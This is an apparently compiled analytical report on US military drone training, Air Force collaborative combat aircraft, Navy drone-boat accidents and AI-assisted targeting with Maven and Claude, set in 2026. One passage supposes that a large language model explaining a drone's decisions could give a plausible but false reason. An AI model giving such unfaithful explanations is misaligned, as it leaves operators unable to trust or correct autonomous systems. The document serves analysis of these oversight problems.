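| UN experts' report | No | Nobody | None |

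A service can work out how many trained people each system needs, as the Air Force did for Predator patrols. A single number for every system would make little sense, because a missile battery and a robotic supply boat place different demands on their crews. The officials who approve an autonomous weapon could require a similar calculation before fielding, along with a count of the people already trained.

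## Small attack drones in the US Army, 2023–2026

By mid-September 2026 the US Army had enough small attack drones, delivered or on the way, for every squad (six to ten soldiers), but not enough qualified pilots for every squad to have one. The Pentagon had been trying to buy cheap drones in large numbers since 2023, but the Army did not open its advanced course in using them as weapons until August 2025.

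These drones have little autonomy. A pilot steers each first-person-view (FPV) drone into its target. Some models can keep heading for a target the pilot has selected if the radio link fails, but Steckler writes that every uncrewed system used in Ukraine still needs at least one pilot.

### Replicator

The Biden administration's Replicator programme had delivered hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline, instead of the promised thousands. Most were Switchblades, small munitions that can circle over an area before attacking. A Switchblade costs roughly $100,000, while most disposable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

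Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason for the shortfall. The programme had no budget of its own, so it used the armed services' money and had to follow their contracting procedures. A committee from the services chose the drones, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade aircraft and its warhead. American factories also had little capacity to build drones in quantity. None of these problems involved training, so better-prepared units would not have received more drones.

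Replicator's lack of new doctrine and organisation did limited harm because so few drones arrived. If the programme had met its target, many more units would have had to work out for themselves how to use the drones.

### Drone Dominance

In June 2025, President Trump ordered the armed forces to expand their use of drones. In a July memorandum, Hegseth wrote that American units lacked "the lethal small drones the modern battlefield requires" (quoted in Sampson, 2026, *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe*). He gave the Army until the end of fiscal 2026, on 30 September 2026, to equip every squad with small drones.

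Drone Dominance, the programme that followed, has a budget of about $1 billion. It buys drones through competitions called Gauntlets, in which the troops who would use the drones fly and judge them. After the first competition, in February 2026, the Pentagon ordered 30,000 drones, according to WHQR's *As small attack drones become vital in warfare* (2026). It hoped to buy another 300,000 the following year and to cut the price from about $5,000 each to less than $2,000. The second Gauntlet, held in Colorado, tested drones for long-range strikes and close-quarters fighting. Its winners will share orders for 60,000 drones, MeriTalk reports.

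Operators therefore gave input on the equipment before the Pentagon bought it. Jeffrey Ding found that such input was missing from the development of the *McCain*'s consoles. The top score in the first Gauntlet, 99.3 out of 100, went to a Ukrainian drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable. The judges counted ease of use, and a drone that is easier to fly should also take less time to learn.

Deliveries were fast this time. Colonel Scott Cuomo, who runs the Marine Corps' weapons training battalion, said the Corps had no FPV attack drones in October 2025 and more than 3,500 by the end of April 2026 (Ceder 2026, *Marine Corps fields 3,500 first-person view attack drones*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later put the American stockpile at about 500,000 drones, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The first two Gauntlets account for at most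 90,000, so his figure presumably includes other types.

### How many pilots the Army has

On 17 September, thirteen days before the deadline, Colonel Gregory Merkl, the Army's director for Drone Dominance, told reporters that the Army had fielded 10,000 drones and was fielding 30,000 more, enough to supply the squads. The remaining problem, he said, was "getting everybody trained at the appropriate level". Every platoon could operate drones, but the Army still had to qualify pilots in the squads, according to Military Times' *As experimental drone battalion ends* (2026). A squad without a pilot could in principle get help from its platoon, which contains several squads.

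Trent Emeneker, a former official at the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies), said the Army and Marine Corps were each training "dozens" of drone operators a year and needed thousands, Defense Daily reports. He thought the Pentagon was concentrating on the product and neglecting everything around it, including training.

Taken literally, Emeneker's "dozens" is too low for the Army. By the end of August, its new course for drone specialists (job code 15X) had already produced more than 250 graduates, several times that number, according to *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026). Colonel Michael Gourgues, whose brigade runs the course, expected 770 by the end of the year. That looks ambitious, since it would take another 520 graduates in four months, or about 17 classes of 30.

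The two statements are consistent if Emeneker counted only pilots trained to fight with FPV drones. The 15X course concentrates on large, long-range drones, so many of its graduates would not count. Merkl described a "capability" in every platoon, which a soldier with a week's training on a camera drone might provide. The Army could therefore have hundreds of soldiers who can fly a drone but far fewer who can hit a moving vehicle with one while the enemy jams the signal. This is an inference, and the two men may simply disagree. They do agree that the Army has bought drones faster than it has trained pilots.

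### American and Ukrainian training compared

| Training | Length | Output |
|---|---|---|
| US Army, Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course | 3 weeks | About 168 a year, with 28 students in each of six classes |
| US Army, 15X specialist course | 15 weeks | More than 250 by the end of August 2026 |
| US Marine Corps, six drone courses | 2 to 15 days | Aimed to certify operators across its infantry and reconnaissance units by May 2026 |
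| Ukraine, more than 30 centres | About 3 months until a pilot is minimally effective | More than 50,000 pilots in 2025 |

The Army's three-week course is at Fort Rucker in Alabama. *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Launches Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course* (Herlick, 2025) describes the first class. Students began with 20 to 25 hours on a flight simulator, a threshold the Army took from interviews with allied forces. They then flew real drones at a mock town, learned to correct artillery fire by watching drone video, and made replacement parts on 3D printers. By July 2026 the instructors had raised the number of live attacks from 5 to 12 and added a final exercise in close-quarters fighting (Herlick, 2026, *Fort Rucker’s Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course ramps up tactical drone training*).

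Captain Rachel Martin set up the Fort Rucker course in 90 days and called it "a catch-up". The first students used simulators and ordinary commercial drones, so the Army could have trained pilots throughout the two years in which Replicator was failing to deliver. The RAF had similarly trained its first fighter controllers at Biggin Hill without radar. Students in 2023 would have learned to fly, although the Army would have had less Ukrainian experience to draw on.

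The Marine Corps relied on shorter courses in more places. *Marine Corps Unveils Drone Training Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) lists seven organisations that could start teaching at once and eight certifications for operators, instructors and the specialists who handle explosive payloads. The Marines introduced the courses as trials so that they could correct problems while the courses were in use.

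Ukraine's three-month training period is hard to compare directly with the three weeks at Fort Rucker, because Ukrainian pilots may spend some of that time at the front. The 15X course is about as long as Ukraine's training, but it divides its 15 weeks among small, medium and large drones. The difference in scale is clearer, because if 50,000 pilots were divided evenly among Ukraine's centres, each centre would have about 1,700, ten times the yearly output of the Fort Rucker course.

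The operator's skill seems to matter a great deal. Kateryna Bondar, who researches drone warfare at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told WHQR that Ukrainian soldiers attribute 80 per cent of a strike's success to the operator. That figure is the soldiers' impression, and enemy jamming must cause many failures whoever is flying. But Ukraine was still recruiting pilots in 2026 even though its drones had become more automated, which suggests that it has not found a substitute for pilots.

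### One pilot for every squad

If the Fort Rucker course had to supply all the squad pilots by itself, the time needed would be:

years = number of squads ÷ (students per class × classes per year)

With 28 students per class and six classes a year, the course could train 168 pilots a year, so qualifying one for each of 1,000 squads would take about six years. A typical light infantry battalion has 27 rifle squads, so each class could supply one battalion, with one graduate to spare.

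The real rate would be lower. Some places go to aviation specialists, and two went to West Point cadets in July 2026. One sergeant spent months trying to enrol. A squad also needs a second pilot to keep using its drones when the first is wounded or on leave, which would double the six years to twelve.

Soldiers also change jobs. If each pilot stays with a squad for three years, a course that graduates 168 pilots a year can keep at most 168 × 3 = 504 squads supplied with a pilot. After the third year, every new graduate replaces a pilot who has left.

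However, the Army expects Fort Rucker's graduates to return to their units and teach others, and never meant the school to train every squad pilot. If each of the 168 graduates taught ten soldiers a year, they would produce 1,680 pilots a year, enough to give 1,000 squads one each in about seven months. The Army could close the gap quickly this way if the graduates have the time, the drones and somewhere to fly.

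Drone training also requires qualified instructors. Defense One (2024) reported that under Army rules only "master trainers" could teach new operators, and that Army special operations forces had very few. The Army has since expanded this training. Fort Benning in Georgia has a master trainer course and planned to start a separate course for operators in October 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Benning prepares Soldiers to fly, fight with drones* (2025). The Georgia National Guard wants master trainers in each of its units.

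Short local courses can reach more people. The U.S. Army's *Fort Leonard Wood Soldiers train to become UAS operators* reports that thirty soldiers took a five-day course at the Missouri base, practising on a small reconnaissance quadcopter. A week of this will teach someone to use a drone to see over a hill, but flying an explosive through a doorway takes much more practice. Commanders who don't distinguish between these skills when they count qualified pilots will overestimate what their squads can do.

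### The case for fielding first

Supporters of rapid fielding can point out that troops cannot learn to fight with drones they have not received. Bondar argues that the United States urgently needs its new drones for training and for working out how they change its tactics and doctrine. Captain Andrew Cannon's Marine company practised with the Archer, a drone chosen in the first Gauntlet, on a base in California. He said that his Marines quickly began to include it in their decisions, partly because they already knew how to use small reconnaissance drones. According to DVIDS's *Expanded Maneuver* (2026), Army units reported similar experiments at a meeting at Fort Rucker in February 2026, after spending a year acquiring drones, trying them out and learning what worked.

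Training also uses up drones. Exercise Saber Junction, held in Germany in August and September 2026, used 2,000 drones, half of them expendable. An army that delayed bulk purchases until its pilots were ready would have too few drones for them to practise with.

Small drones are cheap enough that the Army can afford to buy a bad model and then give it to trainees or throw it away. An order for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each costs $150 million, while the same number of Switchblades would cost $3 billion. Ukraine takes this approach to failures, and it can now approve a new uncrewed system in as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler.

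This argument is stronger for drones than it would have been for Patriot or the *McCain*'s consoles. A battalion can use a mortar if a drone is faulty, but a destroyer's crew cannot do without steering.

### A force that is not in a major war

Ukraine can approve drones quickly partly because it finds out quickly when they fail. A pilot who loses five drones to jamming in a morning can tell the manufacturer that something is wrong. An American infantry battalion in Texas may not face serious jamming until its next large exercise, so it could keep a bad drone for a year without finding out.

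Peacetime rules make this worse. Nearly all units at the February meeting reported trouble with airspace, because existing procedures were not designed for so many small aircraft flying near helicopters. One warrant officer asked for "a simple permissive airspace structure that we can train with". Merkl said that the Army was working with the Federal Aviation Administration, which controls civilian airspace, and other agencies on safe use of radio frequencies. He wanted soldiers to experience jamming at their home bases before they met it in combat. Without that practice, squads may be able to fly their drones only in easy conditions.

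In April and May 2026, about 3,500 US soldiers took part in Combined Resolve, an exercise in Germany where the opposing force included Ukrainian drone operators. The Ukrainians did much better than the Americans, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. This was unsurprising after more than four years of war, and the result does not separate the effect of the Ukrainians' skill from that of their equipment and tactics. But it suggests that "learning by use" depends on having a capable opponent, since soldiers learn much less by flying at a target that does not move or jam them.

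A country at peace also has less reason than Ukraine to accept a poor system, since it can usually wait a few months for a better one. If Ukraine waited, its soldiers would have to fight with fewer drones in the meantime. The strongest counterargument is that a war may start before the United States has finished preparing. Steckler warns that the next conflict may leave no time to redesign doctrine and training, and Ukraine's experience with the F-16 shows how long training can take even in an emergency.

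But this reply supports training early at least as much as buying early. Factories can add shifts after a war begins, though component shortages would limit how much they could make. Experienced pilots would be fighting or teaching, and new ones would still need three months of training. The case for learning by use therefore justifies sending drones to schools and to platoons that have an instructor, but it does not explain why every squad had to receive drones by 30 September, whether or not it had a pilot.

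### More autonomous drones

Automation might reduce the training that pilots need. According to a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Steckler, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. If the drone can fly the last part of the attack itself, a less skilled pilot may be enough. But the strikes were still not very precise, so somebody would have to judge whether the drone was heading for the right vehicle.

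The case for fielding first weakens as drones take over more of that judgment. A pilot who loses the video link usually just loses the drone. A drone that chooses its own targets may attack a friendly vehicle or a civilian car, and withdrawing the model afterwards will not undo the attack. Every drone of that type also runs the same software, so if the software mistakes ambulances for military trucks, thousands of drones may make the same mistake, while a careless pilot affects only the drones he flies.

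Price is a poor guide to how much testing an autonomous drone needs, because even a $2,000 drone can do great harm if it picks the wrong target. Directive 3000.09 would normally require senior review of such a drone, whatever its price. Ukraine has not extended its two-week approach to fully autonomous weapons on any large scale, because people still outperform them. WHQR reports that Russia has begun experimenting with fully autonomous drones, so the pressure to shorten the tests will probably grow.

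### Specialists or a pilot in every squad

The Army is trying both to spread drones through all its units and to create specialists. Every recruit now gets a basic introduction to drones. Those who join the 15X field learn to assemble, repair and fly many types. They can be attached to infantry units or work in separate teams behind the front, much like artillery crews.

A career field for drones keeps experienced soldiers available to write courses, evaluate new drones and train the next instructors. Without one, soldiers may return to ordinary infantry duty after one tour and take their knowledge with them. The Air Force was slow to learn this with the Predator, whose pilots had no separate career field until 2010. In September 2026 Hegseth made a similar argument for new drone specialties in all the services, saying that they needed "institutional knowledge and career paths".

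Instructors find it hard to decide what specialists should learn. Gourgues compared the training to teaching soldiers 30 different weapons when most learn one rifle. His instructors change the course for every class and disagree about whether to spend more time on FPV drones, airspace for larger aircraft or robotics. They aim to produce a "jack of all trades" who can master a new drone in hours. A graduate like this may be very useful to a battalion choosing equipment, but less useful as a pilot than someone who has flown one FPV model 500 times.

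The Army has been less willing to create separate drone units. In November 2025 it told a 600-member infantry battalion in Europe to test the idea, and the battalion studied Ukraine's drone forces. But in August 2026 the Army confirmed that the battalion would return to ordinary airborne infantry work after the Saber Junction exercise. Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of US Army forces in Europe and Africa, said that Ukraine and Russia had built whole drone brigades, while the US Army had chosen "to decentralize; to accelerate learning across all units".

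Members of Congress worried that the Army would lose a way of learning from Ukraine. Homeland Security Newswire connected the closure with the departure of several leaders who had promoted drones, and with the new acting chief of staff's emphasis on "the fundamentals of Soldiering". The Army replied that the battalion had always been temporary. The Army was also sending out another 30,000 drones and enlarging its specialist course, so the closure alone does not show that it was losing interest in drones.

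Spreading drones widely lets squad and platoon leaders learn what a drone can do by having one. But a pilot looking through goggles cannot also watch for the enemy or fire a rifle, a serious loss in a squad of six. The Army would need fewer experts if it kept skilled pilots at platoon level and gave squads enough training to use simple drones and ask for help. This is close to what it had in September 2026, though its orders were to go further.

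### The Autonomous Warfare Command and training

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, the day of the squad deadline. It will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In the US, the services organise, train and equip forces, and most joint commands only use them. Special Operations Command is a partial exception because it has its own schools and budget. If the new command receives similar powers, it could set one qualification standard for drone pilots across the armed forces.

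It is less clear what the command will do about training. The announcements that Vincent describes include no target for the number of trained pilots. The Pentagon began phasing in the new specialties in each military department on the day of the announcement, so the services will start building the career fields before the command exists. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will also set up its own part of the command. Project Agincourt is to bring operators and manufacturers together to change equipment quickly. The command's October 2027 start depends on Congress passing the legislation it needs.

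The Defense Innovation Unit, whose director also helps to lead Project Agincourt, began a smaller effort in October. It sought about 100 pilots from across the services for a competition and planned to keep a standing register of operators (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition*). The register would not provide training, but it could settle the disagreement between Merkl and Emeneker if it recorded which drones each person could fly and when they had last flown against jamming.

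## Air Force and Navy units formed before their uncrewed craft arrived

The US Air Force began preparing operators for its uncrewed fighters in 2023, two years before either of the first two designs flew. The Navy created a career for robotics specialists in 2024, while its fleet of drone boats was still small. Both services were trying to avoid a shortage like the Army's in 2026, when it had more drones than qualified pilots. Even so, an Air Force prototype crashed in April 2026. In two Navy tests in 2025, one drone boat ran over another and a third drone boat capsized a support boat.

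### The Experimental Operations Unit

**Collaborative Combat Aircraft** (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters and carry missiles, sensors or jammers into places too dangerous for a pilot. General Atomics makes the FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril makes the FQ-44 Fury. The prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force expects to have at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032.

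The Experimental Operations Unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, began as a detachment in 2023 and became the equivalent of a squadron in June 2025 (U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit activated, accelerating Collaborative Combat Aircraft integration* (2025)). Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, described its origins at a conference in February 2026 (transcript in Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026)). He started it with one colleague; one of them was a drone pilot and the other an F-35 pilot. Their first brief was the DOTMLPF-P checklist. New equipment typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach a unit. Jensen wanted to cut that to two or three years, and to know how to use the first production aircraft by the time they arrived.

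The RAF had done something similar at Biggin Hill before it had radar. The Predator, by contrast, flew over Bosnia before any service was clearly responsible for its crews. Although the unit started early, Jensen still called many of its tactics "whiteboard ideas" after almost three years. The unit had to go out and prove them, because it had hardly any aircraft to test them with until late 2025.

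### From the simulator to the air

The unit tests its ideas in simulators at Nellis, then checks the results in flight experiments. In a flight over the Nevada range, the unit and the Air Force Research Laboratory linked a real drone, the XQ-67A, with simulated forces (Airforce Technology's *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming*). With this kind of link, a unit that has only a few drones can practise as part of a much larger force.

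The simulators have already influenced the pilots' controls. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, told the February conference that pilots at first wanted to see everything and direct every detail. After watching the software work hundreds of times, they asked for less information and gave the software broad orders, like a quarterback calling plays. By contrast, the Navy had modernised the *McCain*'s bridge without consulting even its own design specialists.

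Helfrich took the pilots' change of habit as a sign of growing trust. Patriot crews also came to trust a machine that usually worked. If software failed once in every 100 missions on average, a pilot would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of watching 300 simulated missions in a row without a fault. A run of 300 successes is therefore only just enough to rule out that failure rate, at which a fleet of 500 aircraft flying one mission each would have about five failures. A simulator also cannot produce a fault that its designers never imagined. Helfrich said the first real flights had matched the simulations, though engineers were still learning to allow for wind.

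Jensen was less convincing about training. When asked whether the unit needed a guidebook and a syllabus for the tablet that pilots use to direct the drones, he replied that nobody has a manual for a smartphone. Making the tablet that simple is a sound aim, but pilots will still need practice for the moment when a drone behaves unexpectedly, just as the *McCain*'s sailors needed it mainly for the rare moment when the ship stopped responding.

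The software will also keep changing. Jensen hopes eventually to report a fault after a flight and receive corrected software the next morning. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center at Nellis, said the service did not yet know how to train pilots to keep up with the changes.

Fighter pilots learn a lot from the debriefing after a flight, in which they question one another until they find the cause of a mistake. At early CCA demonstrations, software engineers had to search through code to find out what the aircraft had done. The unit is working with MIT Lincoln Laboratory on a better method, and Jensen would like a large language model to explain each decision. Such a model could give a plausible but false reason, so Helfrich's engineers are working out how much of the software's actual logic they can extract.

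### Who directs the drones, and how many at once

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a single Fury, which turned broad orders into manoeuvres by itself (Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). The unit's operators can also direct the aircraft from the ground. At Edwards Air Force Base in April, they used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the take-off and send new orders in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

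Jensen expects dozens of people to deal with one drone in a day, as it passes from the ground crew to one fighter and then perhaps to another. At each handover, people could lose track of who is in control, as happened on the *McCain*. Requiring both sides to confirm the transfer would help, but the drone would also need instructions in case the enemy shoots down the pilot directing it.

The Air Force keeps secret how many drones one pilot can direct. In January 2025, Major General Joseph Kunkel, the service's director of force design, said the number was higher than the Air Force had once thought (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*). He also said that month that simple automation had reduced pilots' workload enough for them to use the drones very effectively (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Kill More, Die Less’* (2025)). Jensen was more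 cautious a year later, calling the mental burden of managing other aircraft "quite high", but he expected it to fall as the software improved.

A rough upper limit is:

drones per pilot = share of time the pilot can spare × seconds between orders ÷ seconds per order

If a pilot can spare a quarter of their time, and each drone needs 10 seconds of attention every two minutes, the pilot can direct 0.25 × 120 ÷ 10 = 3 drones. If each drone needs 30 seconds, the pilot can direct only one. These figures are invented, and the formula is optimistic because several drones may need attention at the same moment in a fight. Directing 500 drones in the air at once would take 500 fighters if each directed one drone, or 125 if each directed four.

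Published trials have used few drones. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58 drones standing in for CCA, in a test to study the pilots' workload (Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness*). The October flight used one drone.

Pilots who do not direct the drones also need training. Jensen gave the example of a strike by 150 aircraft, in which every crew must trust the drones to stay at their assigned altitudes. Most of those crews would not be directing drones.

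### Who maintains them

Anduril claims that the Edwards flights needed just "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training. This is the company's own account, and a photograph from the exercise shows Anduril technicians working on the aircraft with the airmen.

The figure probably also leaves out the people who keep the base running. In June and July 2026, the unit took an Australian-built drone, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, to the Pacific island of Rota. Tran (2026) reports in *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026* that a separate wing supplied electricity, communications and guards. The drone's ground control unit would not have worked without that wing's generators.

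The Air Force plans to put CCA into "autonomous fighter squadrons" but had not decided by February 2026 who should serve in them. Jensen's unit was setting aside the usual job codes until it knew whether existing specialists could do the work or the service needed a new career field. Although a drone needs no sleep and no practice to stay proficient, as Jensen noted, its maintainers and the pilots who direct it still need both.

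### Results by December 2026

| Event in 2026 | What the organisers reported | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| April, Edwards | The unit's own people ran every Fury sortie | Anduril staff helped with maintenance |
| June–July, Rota | The unit operated from a small island over 11 days | The MQ-28 is not one of the two types in production |
| July, Creech in Nevada | Military operators ran both production types | No published verdict from the testers who watched |
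| October, F-22 flight | A fighter pilot directed a Fury | One drone, with the manoeuvres undisclosed |
| 26 October, formation flight | Several CCA flew together and practised air combat | The company did not give the number or types of aircraft |
| Late 2026, Emerald Flag in Florida | Four CCA arrived for a large exercise | No results yet |

The first three exercises show that military crews, as well as the manufacturers' engineers, can operate these aircraft. The account of the formation flight is closer to an announcement, since it comes from Shield AI, which makes the software. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) credits that software with enabling the tactics. *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time* (UA.News) points out that details are missing.

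Operational testers from a separate Air Force centre observed the exercise at Creech, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026). Their commander said that such exercises let them gather data for fielding decisions much earlier than usual. Their observations are a better check than the manufacturers' claims, but the testers belong to the service that wants the aircraft. The Air Force also did not announce their findings when it said they had attended.

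An officer in the unit called the Rota trial its first large exercise with CCA. But in September the unit's director of operations, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, said that it had not yet done a large exercise "for real" (UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to Florida's Emerald Flag exercise*). He presumably meant with the two production types. Emerald Flag is therefore the first serious test of whether those two types can work within a large force.

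A YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April shortly after take-off in the California desert, according to AIAA, the American aerospace engineers' institute. General Atomics stopped flying the type while it looked for the cause, so only the Fury took part at Edwards (TWZ's *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials* (2026)). Prototypes do crash, and one loss is weak evidence about how well the unit had prepared its operators.

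### The Navy's squadrons and robotics specialists

The Navy, by contrast, already had a large prototype when it formed its units for uncrewed vessels, though it did not yet have drone boats in large numbers. *Sea Hunter*, a large experimental drone ship, had been sailing since 2016 when the Navy formed Unmanned Surface Vessel Division One in May 2022 to operate its prototypes. Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron Three followed in May 2024, for small, fast drone boats.

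In February 2024 the Navy also created the **Robotics Warfare Specialist** rating (a rating is an enlisted sailor's occupation). The U.S. Navy's *Establishment of the Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating* (2024) makes these sailors responsible for operating and maintaining robotic systems and for expertise in their autonomy. Creating the rating took more than three years, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command. It covers craft in the air, on land, on the water and under water (DVIDS's *Where Robots Dare*), so the Navy, like the Army, must decide how much a specialist should know about each.

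The first members of the Navy's robotics warfare specialist rating came mostly from sailors already working with uncrewed craft. This gave the Navy experienced people at once, as the Air Force had done by reclassifying pilots for its drones in 2011. New recruits were to take the electronics technicians' basic course and then a robotics course. USNI News' *Navy Introduces New Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating* (2024) reports that the Navy planned to open a dedicated basic school by fiscal 2026.

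The rating is open only to sailors on active duty, so the Navy cannot currently build up a reserve of these specialists. Officers also have no equivalent career. An officer could command a drone squadron and then return to ordinary ships, and the people who decide where the boats go would lose that experience.

The Navy did not say how large the rating would become. It called entry "highly selective" and said requirements would determine the numbers, according to C4ISRNET's *Meet the Navy's first robotics warfare specialist*. The number of people needed depends heavily on how many boats one person can supervise. If each round-the-clock post takes five people, supervising 100 boats would take about 500 people with one supervisor per boat, or about 50 with one for every ten boats.

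### The 2025 accidents

In July 2025 the Navy was testing drone boats from rival companies Saronic and BlackSea off the California coast. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. David Jeans of Reuters revealed the collision in a report carried by The Japan Times (2025). Reuters also released a video, described in The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), that confirms the collision but not its cause.

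Weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat in a separate test when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

Dawn, which also carried the Reuters report, attributes both accidents to software failures combined with human error. Communication broke down between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This explanation comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge, not from a published investigation, and the Navy and both companies declined to comment. It does not establish what the operators did wrong or whether more training would have prevented the accidents.

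Better procedures might still have helped. A squadron can require every boat nearby to stop when one stalls, and forbid anyone to tow a drone boat until someone has cut the power to its engine. The towing rule is more reliable because it does not depend on software. Stopping the other boats requires a quick reaction and a working link. At 30 knots a boat covers about 15 metres a second, so it travels about 150 metres if a supervisor takes ten seconds to notice the problem and send a stop command. If the autonomy software cannot communicate with the boat, the command may not work.

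### Software from one company, aircraft from another

The Air Force could face the same kind of fault because it buys its tactical decision-making software separately from the aircraft. In February 2026 a Fury switched from one company's software to another's in mid-flight. Two safeguards should reduce the danger. The companies must follow a common government design for connecting their products, and separate software keeps the aircraft flying safely, so an aircraft should in principle still be able to avoid others nearby if the tactical software fails.

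The Experimental Operations Unit is well placed to test how the aircraft and the pilot react to a lost connection, by cutting it on purpose during an exercise. The Navy's squadrons could do the same with boats, at low speed and with nobody nearby. Sailors and pilots who had rehearsed such a failure would know what to do, though they would still need engineers to repair the fault.

The unit can influence later designs more easily than the first ones. Its flights are meant to help set the requirements for the next group of CCA, according to Defense Daily's *Experimental Operations Unit Flights To Spur CCA Increment 2 Requirements*. The Air Force signed production contracts for the first group months before any of the aircraft joined a large exercise. Helfrich defends this speed by saying that an "85% solution" today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives (U.S. Air Force's *Experimental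 Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*). His argument is reasonable if the missing 15 per cent is software, which the Air Force can replace. If Emerald Flag shows that a pilot can manage only one drone in a fight, the Air Force will need either better software or many more fighters than it may have planned for.

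## AI targeting software in the US military, 2017–2026

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military struck more than 1,000 targets. Its planners used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources, proposes targets and suggests weapons for them. One of the buildings hit that day was a primary school in Minab. By early December the Pentagon had apparently still not published its investigation, so outsiders cannot say how much the software, the data and the staff each contributed to the school being hit. The available evidence suggests that staff could prepare targets much faster than before, and that the Pentagon had cut most of the people whose job was to protect civilians.

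### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to have software identify objects in drone video, as screeners in Florida had done by eye with video of Uruzgan. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that the project went from training its algorithms to live operations in less than a year. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees objected, and Palantir took over. Air Force Times reports that Maven now combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. It also helps assess the damage after a strike.

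Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) draws on the journalist Shashank Joshi to describe how a headquarters turns a commander's request into an order.

| Who acts | What they do | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Asks for targeting options in a given situation | Tasking |
| Intelligence staff | List thousands of possible targets, and places such as schools that nobody may strike | Checking |
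| Weaponeer | Matches each target with an available weapon | Planning |
| Lawyer | Tells the commander what the consequences of a strike would be | Checking |
| Plans staff | Turn the list into a war plan | Planning |
| Operations staff | Write orders for the units that will attack | Tasking |

Pentagon doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a legal review before the commander authorises a strike, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

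Maven mainly speeds up listing targets and choosing weapons. The people who build the list also record what each building is, and everyone later in the process tends to rely on that record. If they record a building as a naval barracks, a lawyer will assess the consequences of bombing a barracks, even if the record is wrong.

Accounts differ on what Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, added to Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts work together but does not recommend targets itself. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

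Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in remarks carried by Hindustan Times that developing targets relies less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other work led by people. "We're not that sophisticated," he added. But his colleagues said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Both claims could be true if analysts had found most of the sites in earlier years and the software mainly sorted them, as seems to have happened with the school.

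### How units learned to use it

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, based in North Carolina, did much of the early work. Starting in 2020, it tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers used the software to find targets and engineers revised it based on their feedback. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later studied the corps and found that it could target artillery "just as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history", as quoted in WTOP News' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). The corps did so with 2,000 fewer people, according to World Journal's *五角大廈積極推動AI作戰 部分高階將領態度保留*. The comparison probably overstates the corps's performance, because the benchmark was a headquarters from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was fighting a real enemy.

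The corps also compared Maven with its own analysts. Kane and Chaudhry report that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and the analysts 84 per cent. Staff who know those figures have good reason to check the software's output. Nobody has published a newer comparison, so the gap may have changed since.

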